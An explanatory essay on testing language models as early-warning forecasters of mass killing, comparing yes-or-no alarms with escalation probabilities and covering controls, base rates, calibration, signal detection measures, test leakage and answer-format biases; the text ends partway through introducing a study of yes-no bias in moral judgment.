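# Asking Language Models for the Probability of Genocide Instead of a Yes or No Alarm

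## Two ways of asking a model whether persecution will escalate

Early warning of mass atrocities means trying to identify where large-scale killing may begin before it does. Governments, aid agencies and human rights groups use field reports, expert surveys and statistical models to do this. Researchers have also begun to test large language models on related work. These programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions about an account of events.

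An analyst who gives a model an account of persecution can ask for a yes or no answer on whether it is the prelude to genocide, or for the probability of mass killing. (The 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as killing and other acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part.) The two questions can produce very different numbers of false alarms from the same model on the same accounts.

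### One scenario, two questions

In an invented case, the government of a mid-sized country orders all members of a religious minority to enter their names and addresses in a police registry. A month later, a decree bars everyone on the registry from working in medicine, law or the grain trade. State radio starts a nightly programme that calls the minority parasites and traitors. Nobody has reported any killings.

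The analyst can give a model this account and ask, "Is this the prelude to genocide?" The reply, yes or no, is a *binary alarm*. Or the analyst can ask, "What is the probability that, within the next two years, armed groups in this country will deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians of this minority within a twelve-month period?" The reply, say 30%, is an *escalation probability*, the model's probability that a defined outcome follows within a defined time.

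The death toll and the twelve months in that question come from the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a ranking that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum publishes. *Why we assess risks of mass killing rather than genocide* explains that the project forecasts mass killing partly because a statistical model needs many past cases to find a pattern, and genocides are too rare to provide them.

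People have answered questions of this kind for years. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) describes a pool of experts who considered, for example, whether a new episode of mass killing would begin in Yemen before 2016. People would ordinarily answer that question yes or no, but the experts gave a probability, which they could revise whenever they changed their minds in response to news.

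The organisers would have learned much less from a bare yes. One expert may say yes at a probability of 15%, because a risk of that size already justifies action, while another may say it only at 80%. A yes from a language model is ambiguous in the same way.

### Why a test needs controls

The scenario includes a registry because registries have preceded past atrocities. Kennedy points out in *Atrocities do not begin with killing* that lists exist long before mass graves do. She reasons back from atrocities that happened to the steps that led to them. A forecaster has to reason in the other direction, and so needs to know how often registries, trade bans and hostile broadcasts occur without mass killing following, which a study of genocides alone cannot show.

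A test that contains only genocides has the same defect. If an evaluator collects fifty accounts of the months before historical genocides, a model that answers yes to every text will score fifty out of fifty. The test therefore needs both *escalating scenarios*, in which mass killing follows the warning signs, and *controls*, in which similar warning signs appear but mass killing does not follow. The controls need similar warning signs because a model shows very little by answering no to an account of a peaceful country.

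Sierra Leone comes close to being such a case. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* assesses the statistical model that the project used in 2020, which estimates each country's risk of a new mass killing from indicators such as population size, infant mortality and past mass killing. Applied to earlier years, the model put Sierra Leone's risk above 10% from 1994 until 2003, with a peak of 25%. The country was at war for most of that time, but by the project's count no new episode of mass killing began. The project hesitates to call this a faulty warning, since even at 25% a new episode was unlikely.

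Too many quiet cases can also make a forecaster look better than it is. A new mass killing begins in about one country in a hundred each year, so a model that never forecasts one is right about 99% of the time, as the Early Warning Project points out, but it is useless. An evaluator therefore has to score the escalating scenarios and the controls separately.

### Eight scenarios and four measures

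The table uses invented numbers as a worked example. An evaluator asks a model both questions about each of four escalating scenarios and four controls, with a separate conversation for each question.

| Scenario | What follows | Binary alarm | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating 1 | Mass killing | Yes | 0.9 |
| Escalating 2 | Mass killing | Yes | 0.8 |
| Escalating 3 | Mass killing | Yes | 0.7 |
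| Escalating 4 | Mass killing | Yes | 0.6 |
| Control 1 | No mass killing | Yes | 0.55 |
| Control 2 | No mass killing | Yes | 0.4 |
| Control 3 | No mass killing | No | 0.2 |
| Control 4 | No mass killing | No | 0.1 |

The *hit rate* is the share of escalating scenarios that raise an alarm, here four out of four, or 100%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of controls that raise an alarm, here two out of four, or 50%. Both rates are 100% for a model that always answers yes and 0% for one that always answers no.

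It is easy to confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that turn out to be false. In the table that share is two out of six, or a third, and it would grow if the evaluator added more controls of the same kind, while the false-alarm rate would stay where it is. The gap can be very large in practice. The Early Warning Project treats a risk of 4% or more as high. That line picks out roughly thirty of some 160 countries a year, so fewer than one quiet country in five gets an alarm. It caught 71% of the mass killings that began after 1994. But quiet countries are so numerous that the project counts about twenty false alarms for every new mass killing. (Its page uses the word "specificity" for the false-alarm rate. Statisticians normally mean the opposite by it, the share of quiet cases that raise no alarm.)

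*Discrimination* is how well the answers rank escalating scenarios above controls, whatever the threshold for an alarm. To measure it, the evaluator pairs every escalating scenario with every control and calculates the share of pairs in which the escalating scenario has the higher probability. The four escalating scenarios and four controls make sixteen pairs, and the invented model ranks all sixteen correctly, the closest being 0.6 against 0.55. The Early Warning Project reports the same measure, called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), for its statistical model. Its AUROC was 0.85, meaning that a randomly drawn case of mass killing had a higher risk score than a randomly drawn quiet case about 85% of the time.

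The same count works for the yes or no answers. In eight of the sixteen pairs, the model answers yes for the escalating scenario and no for the control. In the other eight, it answers yes for both. Ties get the usual half credit, so the yes or no answers score twelve out of sixteen, or 0.75, compared with 1.0 for the probabilities. The same model therefore looks less able on the same accounts when it can only answer yes or no.

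*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the cases to which a model gives 20%, about 20% should escalate. Calibration is separate from discrimination. If the invented model had halved all its probabilities, it would still order every pair correctly, so its discrimination would still be perfect, but its average probability would be about 27% in a set where half of the scenarios escalate. A model that answered 50% every time would match the overall frequency exactly but could not rank any pair. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, depends on both calibration and discrimination.

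### Unable to tell, or quick to say yes?

The model gave every escalating scenario a higher probability than every control, so it can distinguish persecution that ends in mass killing from persecution that does not. The yes or no answers alone would suggest otherwise, because the model raised an alarm for half of the controls.

If both columns reflect the same reading of the evidence, the model switched from no to yes somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. This is an assumption, since a model may produce a probability and a yes-or-no answer in different ways. The level of evidence at which a respondent switches is its *criterion*, and this one is low. A low criterion can be reasonable because missing a genocide is far worse than opening a needless inquiry. An evaluator who wanted fewer false alarms could count only probabilities of 0.6 or more as alarms. That would give four hits and no false alarms,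 but it is easy to choose a threshold that works this well once the outcomes are known.

Another invented model gives the same eight yes or no answers, and so has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, but it attaches 0.7 to every yes and 0.15 to every no. This time no choice of line separates the two controls with a false alarm from the four escalating scenarios, because all six have the same probability. A high false-alarm rate alone therefore does not show whether a model cannot tell the cases apart or only answers yes readily.

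In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two language models to forecast, yes or no, whether deaths from armed conflict in a given country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The prompt contained only the country and the period. Of the 660 test cases, drawn from 22 countries, 132 escalated. In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per conflict event, among them Myanmar, Yemen and South Sudan, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered yes all 210 times. It caught all 53 escalations but raised 157 false alarms. In Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no all 120 times and missed all five escalations. Nemkova concludes that people in neglected conflicts get AI that "cannot distinguish stable from escalating periods".

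The 210 identical answers do not show that Llama was unable to distinguish months before an escalation from quiet ones. Nemkova did not ask for probabilities. A model that put the chance of escalation at 60% before an escalation and 35% before a quiet month would have given the same answers if it said yes to anything above 30%. The conclusion may still be right, since the prompt contained only a name and a date, and Llama had little information to distinguish one month in Yemen from the next.

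Another run of the experiment, in which Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt, provides better evidence. Llama's answers on the same 210 cases began to vary. The published figures imply that it caught 21 of the 53 escalations (40%) and raised a false alarm in 49 of the 157 other cases (31%). For GPT-4o, they imply rates of 15% and 22%, which is worse than guessing. A readiness to say yes can't explain these results, because it would raise both rates together. The results suggest that the models are weak at distinguishing escalations from other cases, at least with evidence in that form.

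The task was hard for other methods too. A simple statistical model that used only recent figures on violence had a hit rate of 64% on these cases and, by the same calculation, a false-alarm rate of 53%. Its F1 score, Nemkova's main measure, was 0.400, while Llama scored 0.403 by answering yes every time. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that prove correct and gives no credit for a correct no, so a useful forecaster can score the same as one that always answers yes.

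A lean towards one answer is easier to see in a different task. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had models sort reports of events in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, labelled up to 18.29% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. If it had simply confused the two categories, it would more likely have made errors in both directions. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on African conflict reports sorted over 94% of the same events correctly, so the reports contained enough information to classify most of them. But the models were labelling past events, which is at best a hint about how they would forecast.

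### What evidence there is

No published study appears to have asked a model both questions about a set of persecution accounts that includes controls. Searches of preprints, the wider web and the news found none.

The closest test involving atrocities is *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026), which examines how models talk about them. It ran nine model configurations from four companies through 90 conversations each, set in places such as Myanmar, eastern Congo and the Balkans, and scored them for faults that included denying genocide, drawing a false balance between the parties and failing to recognize ethnic slurs. Failure rates ran from 6% to 47%. When users pressed for "balance" about crimes on which courts had already ruled, five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time. A model's answers on this subject can evidently shift with the user's framing. The scores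 do not measure ability to forecast, since the models had no outcome to predict.

Evidence on the two questions has to come from neighbouring tasks:

- Conflict forecasting is the closest in subject. Besides Nemkova's yes or no test there is *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), in which models chose between escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict and peace for a coming period and estimated the number of deaths.
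- In risk scoring, a model rates how likely a person or a case is to come to a bad outcome, and the evaluator can check the rating against the record.
- Studies of moral judgment show how far a yes or no depends on the way someone puts the question, though they have no later event to check against.
- Work on confidence elicitation compares the number a model attaches to an answer with how often such answers are right.

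None of these tasks involves a registry or a hostile broadcast, so their results may not carry over to persecution.

Language models will estimate the probability of a catastrophe when asked. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similar loss of power. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and we can't yet check whether they are calibrated because the outcome is unknown.

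On questions whose outcomes become known, current models seem to be considerably better than the two Nemkova tested, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, which both date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophic events. The institute reports that the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with the strongest records in forecasting tournaments. This is the institute's own assessment and does not concern persecution, but it is a reason not to treat the results of the two older models as the limit of what a language model can distinguish.

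## What event, time span and population a probability refers to

People can check a forecast only if it is about something that either happens or doesn't. A yes to "Is this the prelude to genocide?" doesn't meet that standard, because it may mean that the account resembles the months before past genocides, that the risk is higher than in most countries, or that genocide is more likely than not.

India's position in the Early Warning Project's ranking shows how much these meanings differ. According to the project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), its statistical model identifies the countries that look most similar today to countries where a mass killing began within a year or two. In the next edition, from December 2025, India ranked fourth out of 168 countries, and the project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* classes the top 30 as high risk. If "prelude"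 means resemblance or raised risk, the answer for India is yes. But the estimated chance of a new mass killing there before the end of 2026 was only 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. That is nearly five times the average in the previous edition, but it still means a mass killing will probably not happen. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* printed the figure as 75%, which would mean a mass killing was likely.

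The word "prelude" is also a problem, because events are a prelude to genocide only if genocide follows. If two governments issued the same registration decree in the same month, it would be a prelude only in the country where genocide followed. Taken literally, the question's correct answer is no for every control, whatever the account contains, and nobody could have known that at the time. A model might instead take the word loosely and answer yes because the account looks like Rwanda in 1993. The resemblance may be real, but the evaluator will still count a false alarm.

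### Writing a question that events can settle

The previous section's question about the invented country already named an outcome, a death toll and a deadline. A stricter version could read:

> Today is 1 March of year 1. What is the probability that, before 1 March of year 3, state or non-state armed groups based in this country will deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians because they belong to this minority, with all of these deaths occurring within twelve months?

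Most of this wording follows the Early Warning Project's definition of mass killing, and each part prevents a possible dispute at the deadline. "Armed groups based in this country" leaves out a massacre by an invading army. The project excludes these too, because it can forecast killings within a country more reliably. "Deliberately" and "because they belong to this minority" leave out people who die in crossfire. The threshold of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a campaign that kills 950 people counts as a no, but it lets a forecaster and an evaluator apply the same standard. They also need to agree on who counts the deaths. The Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing* lists public datasets and the reports of international organizations among its sources.

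A question about a real country should also specify whether ongoing killing counts. The project estimates only the risk of a new episode, and it treats an existing one as over after three consecutive years with fewer than 100 deaths in the victim group. Seven of the fifteen highest-ranked countries in the 2024–25 edition already had a mass killing in progress. For Sudan, one of the highest-ranked, the estimate therefore refers to killing by a different perpetrator or of a different group. A model asked whether mass killing will occur in Sudan could correctly answer close to 100%, but that answer would not be comparable to the project's estimate.

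The deadline can change the answer more than any detail in the account. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of mass killing at 10% every year. The risk is then 19% over two years and 52% over seven. This forecaster could honestly answer yes when asked whether the persecution "will end in mass killing", with no date, and no when the same question has a two-year limit.

The probability also depends on which victims it covers. India's 7.5% covers the killing of any group, so the chance that a particular minority is the victim can't be higher and is probably lower. An evaluator who compares a model's answer about one minority with the project's figure for the whole country is comparing the probabilities of two different events.

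### Why the question asks about mass killing

One reason to forecast mass killing rather than genocide is that genocide is rare. The Early Warning Project cites a count by the political scientist Barbara Harff, who found only 36 cases worldwide between 1955 and 1997, even though she included attempts to destroy political groups, which the 1948 Genocide Convention leaves out.

The project's other reason for using the term "mass killing" is political. People have used the word "genocide" as a rhetorical weapon for decades, and public arguments over whether a case deserves the label do not always help the potential victims. The project aims to issue warnings without taking sides in those arguments. "Mass killing" is less emotionally charged and doesn't have the same consequences in international law.

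Both reasons apply to a test of language models. An evaluator needs enough escalating scenarios to calculate a hit rate, and needs labels that other people will accept. Courts may take many years to establish the intent that the legal definition of genocide requires, and governments go on disputing it afterwards. Death counts are often uncertain, but they may be available within a year or two of the deadline. The word "genocide" may also affect the answer directly, since a model might avoid accusing a government of genocide while still rating large-scale killing as likely.

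Mass killing and genocide cover different events. Mass killing includes the slaughter of villagers whom an army suspects of helping rebels, even if nobody wants to destroy them as a people. It excludes acts that the Genocide Convention covers but that need not kill anyone, such as measures to prevent births within a group. But the Early Warning Project finds that virtually all genocides include killing on the scale of its definition, so the probability of mass killing is roughly an upper limit on the probability of genocide. An analyst who cares about the difference can also ask how probable it is that, if mass killing occurs, the perpetrators intend to destroy the group.

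### Where the labels come from

An evaluator labels a historical case by its single outcome, such as whether Sierra Leone had a new mass killing in 1996. The label does not show how likely that outcome was beforehand.

A forecast of 15% on a control, a case that did not escalate, is not an error in itself. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 85 of every 100 cases to which it gives 15% will be controls. An evaluator can find fault with these forecasts only by looking at many cases together. The forecasts would be poor if only 2 of the 100 cases escalated, or if another forecaster with the same information had given the controls 5% and the escalating cases 40%.

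Some controls may have had no mass killing because somebody acted to prevent it. The Early Warning Project publishes its estimates so that governments will try to prevent what it warns of, and when they succeed, a correct estimate of high risk is paired with the label "no mass killing". Other labels may be wrong, especially where a government keeps observers out and nobody counts the dead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for a set of forecasting questions labelled by an automated search system. Errors of that size matter a great deal when the event occurs in only one or two cases in a hundred.

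An invented scenario has no outcome until its author stipulates one. The registry story's author could end it with a massacre, or with the government falling and its successor burning the registry. A model given only the opening has to give the same answer for both versions, so its score depends on which ending the author chose, though nothing in the opening makes either one correct. In a full set of invented scenarios, good discrimination therefore shows that the model's answers match the author's beliefs about which kinds of persecution escalate. Those beliefs may be well informed, but if the author wrongly believes that hostile broadcasts matter more than past massacres, a model that makes the same mistake will get the best score.

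### How the outcome leaks into a test

Backtesting uses historical cases to test a forecaster without waiting years for outcomes. The evaluator gives the model only what observers knew at some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. This works only if the outcome is hidden from the model, and Paleka and colleagues show that it often leaks.

The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. One benchmark consisted of questions that had been settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question before 2036, so anyone who knew how the questions were selected could infer the answer. At least 3.8% of the benchmark had this defect. Questions about mass killing are prone to it because they can be settled as yes as soon as the killing begins, but as no only at the deadline. Evaluators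 should therefore use only cases whose deadline has already passed.

Hindsight can also shape a question's wording. When researchers generate forecasting questions from old news reports, the questions tend to concern things that happened, in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, which are far simpler than language models, could answer the yes or no questions in one set of this kind with over 80% accuracy because the questions contained shortcuts.

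Someone writing accounts of persecution can easily make the same mistake. Historians write far more about the registries that preceded genocides than about those that led nowhere, so the escalating scenarios will probably be longer, more vivid and full of details that only seemed important later. A simple classifier is a useful check here too. If it can separate the escalating accounts from the others by length and word choice, a language model's success on them shows little about its ability to forecast.

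Models that can search the web create a further problem, because date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Later information would probably contaminate a search for the early signs of a genocide in the same way. A fixed archive of documents from the period would at least exclude pages updated later.

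The hardest leak to prevent comes from the model's training data, which may already include the outcome. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place of the November meeting. They can't rule out a good guess, since the press had already discussed a possible visit by October. It is safest to use only events after the model's release, but a new mass killing begins only once or twice a year, so an evaluator who wanted fifty escalating scenarios would have to wait between 25 and 50 years.

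Disguising historical cases is the obvious solution, but changing the names may not be enough for a test of forecasting. An account of a small, crowded African country where identity cards record ethnicity and a private radio station calls the minority cockroaches is still recognizably Rwanda before April 1994. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar disguise in a simulated wargame, simplifying the histories and aims of real countries and naming them after colours.

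A model that recognizes Rwanda can score a hit without any skill in forecasting, and one that recognizes a control can avoid a false alarm the same way. If a control resembles Rwanda, the model may mistake it for Rwanda and raise a false alarm. The evaluator can ask the model in a separate conversation which real case each account describes, and drop any account whose case it names. This catches only some of the recognized cases, because a model may hold information that it doesn't produce when asked, as GPT-4o's denial suggests.

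A more thorough disguise may change facts that helped cause the killing. If the evaluator moves the country to another continent, changes the minority's share of the population and replaces the civil war with an economic crisis, the model will probably not recognize the case. But the account then describes a country that never existed, and the evaluator has stipulated its label, as in an invented scenario.

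### From the test set to the world

Even a clean test has an artificial population, because evaluators tend to include about as many controls as escalating scenarios, while mass killing is rare in the world. The Early Warning Project puts the annual base rate at about 1.4% of countries, or roughly two new episodes a year. According to The Wire, the project's December 2025 edition gives one or two a year, which is 0.6% to 1.2% of 168 countries. An annual rate of 1.4% implies about 2.8% over two years, although the average two-year estimate from the project's 2024–25 model is only 1.6%. A round 2% over two years is close enough for a worked example.

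Bayes' rule converts a probability from one population to another:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how common the evidence is before mass killing divided by how common it is in cases where none follows.

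In a test set where half the cases escalate, the prior odds are 1. If an account justifies a probability of 90% there, the posterior odds are 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 2/98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 9 gives posterior odds of 0.184, so the same account justifies a probability of 15.5%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 countries have a mass killing over a two-year period, and evidence of this strength appears in 90% of those 20 and in 10% of the other 980. The evidence then appears in 18 countries that have a mass killing and 98 that don't. Of these 116 countries, 15.5% have a mass killing.

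Applied to the eight invented scenarios from the previous section, the conversion has this effect:

| Scenario | Probability if half the cases escalate | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating 1 | 90% | 9 | 15.5% |
| Escalating 2 | 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
| Escalating 3 | 70% | 2.33 | 4.5% |
| Escalating 4 | 60% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Control 1 | 55% | 1.22 | 2.4% |
| Control 2 | 40% | 0.67 | 1.3% |
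| Control 3 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.5% |
| Control 4 | 10% | 0.11 | 0.2% |

The scenarios stay in the same order, but if an evaluator counts every probability above 50% as an alarm, the first column of probabilities gives four hits and one false alarm, while the last gives no alarms. The model's assessment of the danger has not decreased. In the 2024–25 edition, only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had a two-year risk above 10%, so a country at 15.5% would rank near the top worldwide.

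The conversion assumes that the test cases without mass killing are a representative sample of countries where none occurs. A good set of persecution accounts deliberately violates this assumption by including controls that also have registries and hostile broadcasts. Its likelihood ratios therefore compare persecution that escalates to mass killing with persecution that doesn't. The matching base rate is the share of countries persecuting a minority in this way that go on to mass killing. It should be well above 2%, because most of the 168 countries aren't carrying out such persecution.

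Suppose, again with invented figures, that such persecution is visible before half of all mass killings and in 5% of other cases. Persecution then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the risk from 2% to about 17%. If an account gets 60% in a test with matched controls, its details have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the risk further, to 23%. Without the matched controls, the same 60% became 3%. An evaluator who applies the world's base rate to a test made up of persecution cases will therefore badly understate the danger.

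### Prompts that never state the population

Most people who ask a model how likely mass killing is will not specify a population, so the answer depends on which one the model assumes. It might be all countries, countries that persecute a minority, or the stories people show to a language model when they ask about genocide, half of which may well escalate. Two models that give the evidence the same weight could answer 90% and 15.5% because they assume different populations.

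If an evaluator applies one fixed threshold to both models, the model that assumes a more dangerous population will raise more false alarms on the controls, even if it is just as good at telling controls from escalating scenarios. The yes or no question also leaves the population unspecified, and its answer gives the evaluator no probability to adjust for a different population. Ranking accounts by one model's probabilities is safer, provided that the model assumes the same population for every account.

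The evaluator can specify the population in the question. For an account of a real country, the prompt might ask how often the event occurs among all countries whose governments have recently taken similar measures. For an invented scenario, the only population with known outcomes is the set of scenarios the author wrote, so the prompt has to state what share of them escalate if the model's probabilities are to be judged against those outcomes. Experiments would have to show whether models use this information properly.

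A model that has to supply its own base rate may take it from its training texts, which are not a representative sample of history. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar problem in 2024, after running simulations in which one language model controlled eight nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. None of the five models they tested, all from 2023, showed statistically significant de-escalation, even in a scenario that began without an attack, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. One hypothesis they offer is that models lean towards escalation because the international relations research in their training data concentrates on how nations escalate, but they say this still needs testing.

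The results give the idea only weak support. Some of the simulated nations were instructed to change the world order and others to defend it, so there was conflict even in the neutral scenario. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from OpenAI, also behaved very differently in that scenario, with average escalation scores of about 21 and 10. If the two learned from much the same literature, the literature can't be the whole explanation. A model that chooses aggressive moves for a nation also doesn't necessarily overestimate how often persecution ends in mass killing.

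A more direct test would ask a model for the chance of a new mass killing within two years in an unspecified country. An answer far above 2% or 3% would mean the model uses too high a base rate. The same test for countries that have just put a minority on a police registry would need a base rate for those countries alone.

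## What a yes or no answer measures

A model's yes or no answer to an account of persecution depends on how strongly it judges the account to point to mass killing and on how strong the evidence must be before it answers yes. Both factors affect the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory can apply to any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart. It also works for judgments about texts. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* uses it to study people who judge whether sentences are acceptable, some of whom lean towards yes or no whatever the sentence.

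### Separating discrimination from the criterion

The theory assumes that each account gives the respondent some amount of evidence that mass killing is coming. Escalating scenarios give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some controls give more than some escalating scenarios. In the standard version, the amounts in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. The respondent answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds its criterion.

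The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then enough to calculate both discrimination and the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The quantity d′, pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it is 0 for a respondent who cannot tell the groups apart. The quantity c is the position of the criterion, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. It is negative when the respondent leans towards yes and positive when the respondent leans towards no.

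Suppose two models are each tested on 100 escalating scenarios and 100 controls. The first flags 95 of the escalating scenarios and raises false alarms on 40 controls. The second flags 75 escalating scenarios and raises 11 false alarms.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager model | 95% | 40% | 1.645 | −0.253 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Cautious model | 75% | 11% | 0.674 | −1.227 | 1.90 | 0.28 |

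The two models have the same d′, so they are equally good at telling escalating scenarios from controls, even though the cautious model raises far fewer false alarms. If the eager model answered yes only on stronger evidence, it could match the cautious model's 11 false alarms, but it would then also miss 25 escalating scenarios.

The criterion also corresponds to a probability. Evidence that only just produces a yes is e^(d′c) times as common in escalating scenarios as in controls. This likelihood ratio is 0.27 for the eager model and 1.69 for the cautious one. In a test where half the accounts escalate, Bayes' rule converts these ratios to probabilities, so a yes from the eager model means the probability of escalation is at least 21%, and a yes from the cautious model means it is at least 63%. An evaluator who had probabilities from both models could apply the same threshold to both, but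 yes or no answers don't allow this.

The formulas assume that the two curves have equal width, and a single pair of rates is not enough to confirm this. The Early Warning Project's statistical model allows a rough check. Its hit rate of 71% and false-alarm rate of about 18% give a d′ of about 1.5. If the widths are equal, AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2, so the model's AUROC of 0.85 also gives a d′ of about 1.5. Because the two estimates agree, the assumption seems to hold well enough for this model, though it may not for a language model.

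A change in c also doesn't show why the answers changed. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, a study of how people see movement, notes that the criterion can shift because the senses encode the evidence differently. Similarly, if the word "genocide" in the question makes a language model give more weight to the hostile broadcasts in an account, its false-alarm rate may rise even though it requires as much evidence as before.

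### Asking for yes or no instead of a rating

If the form of the answer moves the criterion, a model should give different verdicts when asked for a rating instead of a yes or no. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Five models answered as survey respondents with given ages, incomes and political views. They either rated their support from 0 to 10 or answered yes for support and no for opposition. When ratings above 5 are counted as support, the models supported the statements 74.5% of the time on the scale and 60.7% of the time with yes or no.

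Part of this gap may come from where Lu and colleagues divided the scale, since a rating of 6 expresses only weak support. The word "no" does not explain all of the gap, because support was also lower than on the scale when the models answered with 1 for support and 0 for opposition (65.7%) and when the numbers were reversed (58.7%). People can lean toward yes instead. In a survey of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, respondents were 13% more likely to answer yes with only two options than with a scale.

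A second experiment used 213 news headlines that eight people had already rated from negative to positive. The models' ratings on a scale had no consistent bias compared with the human ratings, but when the models had to choose between "positive" and "negative", they leaned towards "negative". When the neutral letters K and L stood for the two options, 24.6% of the models' answers were positive, compared with 39.9% on the scale.

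The models were also biased towards the word "no", which could outweigh their lean towards negative verdicts. When asked whether a headline was negative, they answered "yes" about 41% of the time, although about 60% of their ratings had been negative. This version of the question is the most like a genocide alarm, because "yes" is the grim answer in both. The result suggests that asking for a yes or no could produce fewer alarms than asking for a rating, in both escalating and control scenarios.

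*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a similar tendency in tasks with correct answers. Acquiescence bias is people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown in a survey. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, in nine tasks. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

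In English, every model rejected the first option more often when a plain yes or no question replaced the neutral question, which showed both options. GPT-4o chose the second option for 37% of the 3,394 English questions in the neutral version but answered no to 63% of them in the yes or no version. Its correct rejections rose by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%. If a yes counts as an alarm, hits and false alarms both fell, as they do when the criterion for answering yes rises. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

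Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The published counts better fit a tendency to reject a statement when the question puts only that statement forward. GPT-4o rejected the statement 58% of the time when asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", or the equivalent in another task, and 57% of the time when asked whether it disagreed, where rejecting the statement meant answering yes. A preference for the word "no" would have made rejection more common in the first version than in the second. All five models rejected the statement more often in both versions than in the neutral one. For a plain genocide question, either explanation predicts fewer alarms. Their predictions differ only when "no" means agreement, as in "Do you disagree that this is the prelude to genocide?" A preference for the word "no" would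 then produce more alarms, while a readiness to reject the statement would produce fewer.

Other models lean strongly towards yes. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short inferences about words such as "might" and "probably". One asked whether somebody who "must be at the party" will probably be there. Each question had a correct answer, so the results give the equivalent of a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, answered yes to 94% of the questions where yes was correct and about 90% of those where it was wrong. For Google's Gemma 4 E2B, the figures were 23% and about 10% respectively. Both models were poor at the task, with d′ values of roughly 0.2 and 0.5, but an evaluator who looked only at false alarms would have thought Gemma excellent.

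Hasan and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no from its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes. The difference ran from −0.66 for the Gemma model to +0.84 for the Qwen model. It was closer to zero for larger commercial models, at +0.10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.34 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models might do better with it on.

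### The word, its place and the verdict

A yes or no question normally combines the word "yes", its position and the verdict it expresses, so any of the three could be the reason a model answers yes too often. Huang (2026) separated them in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1,353,104 trials with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The questions concerned twenty moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others.

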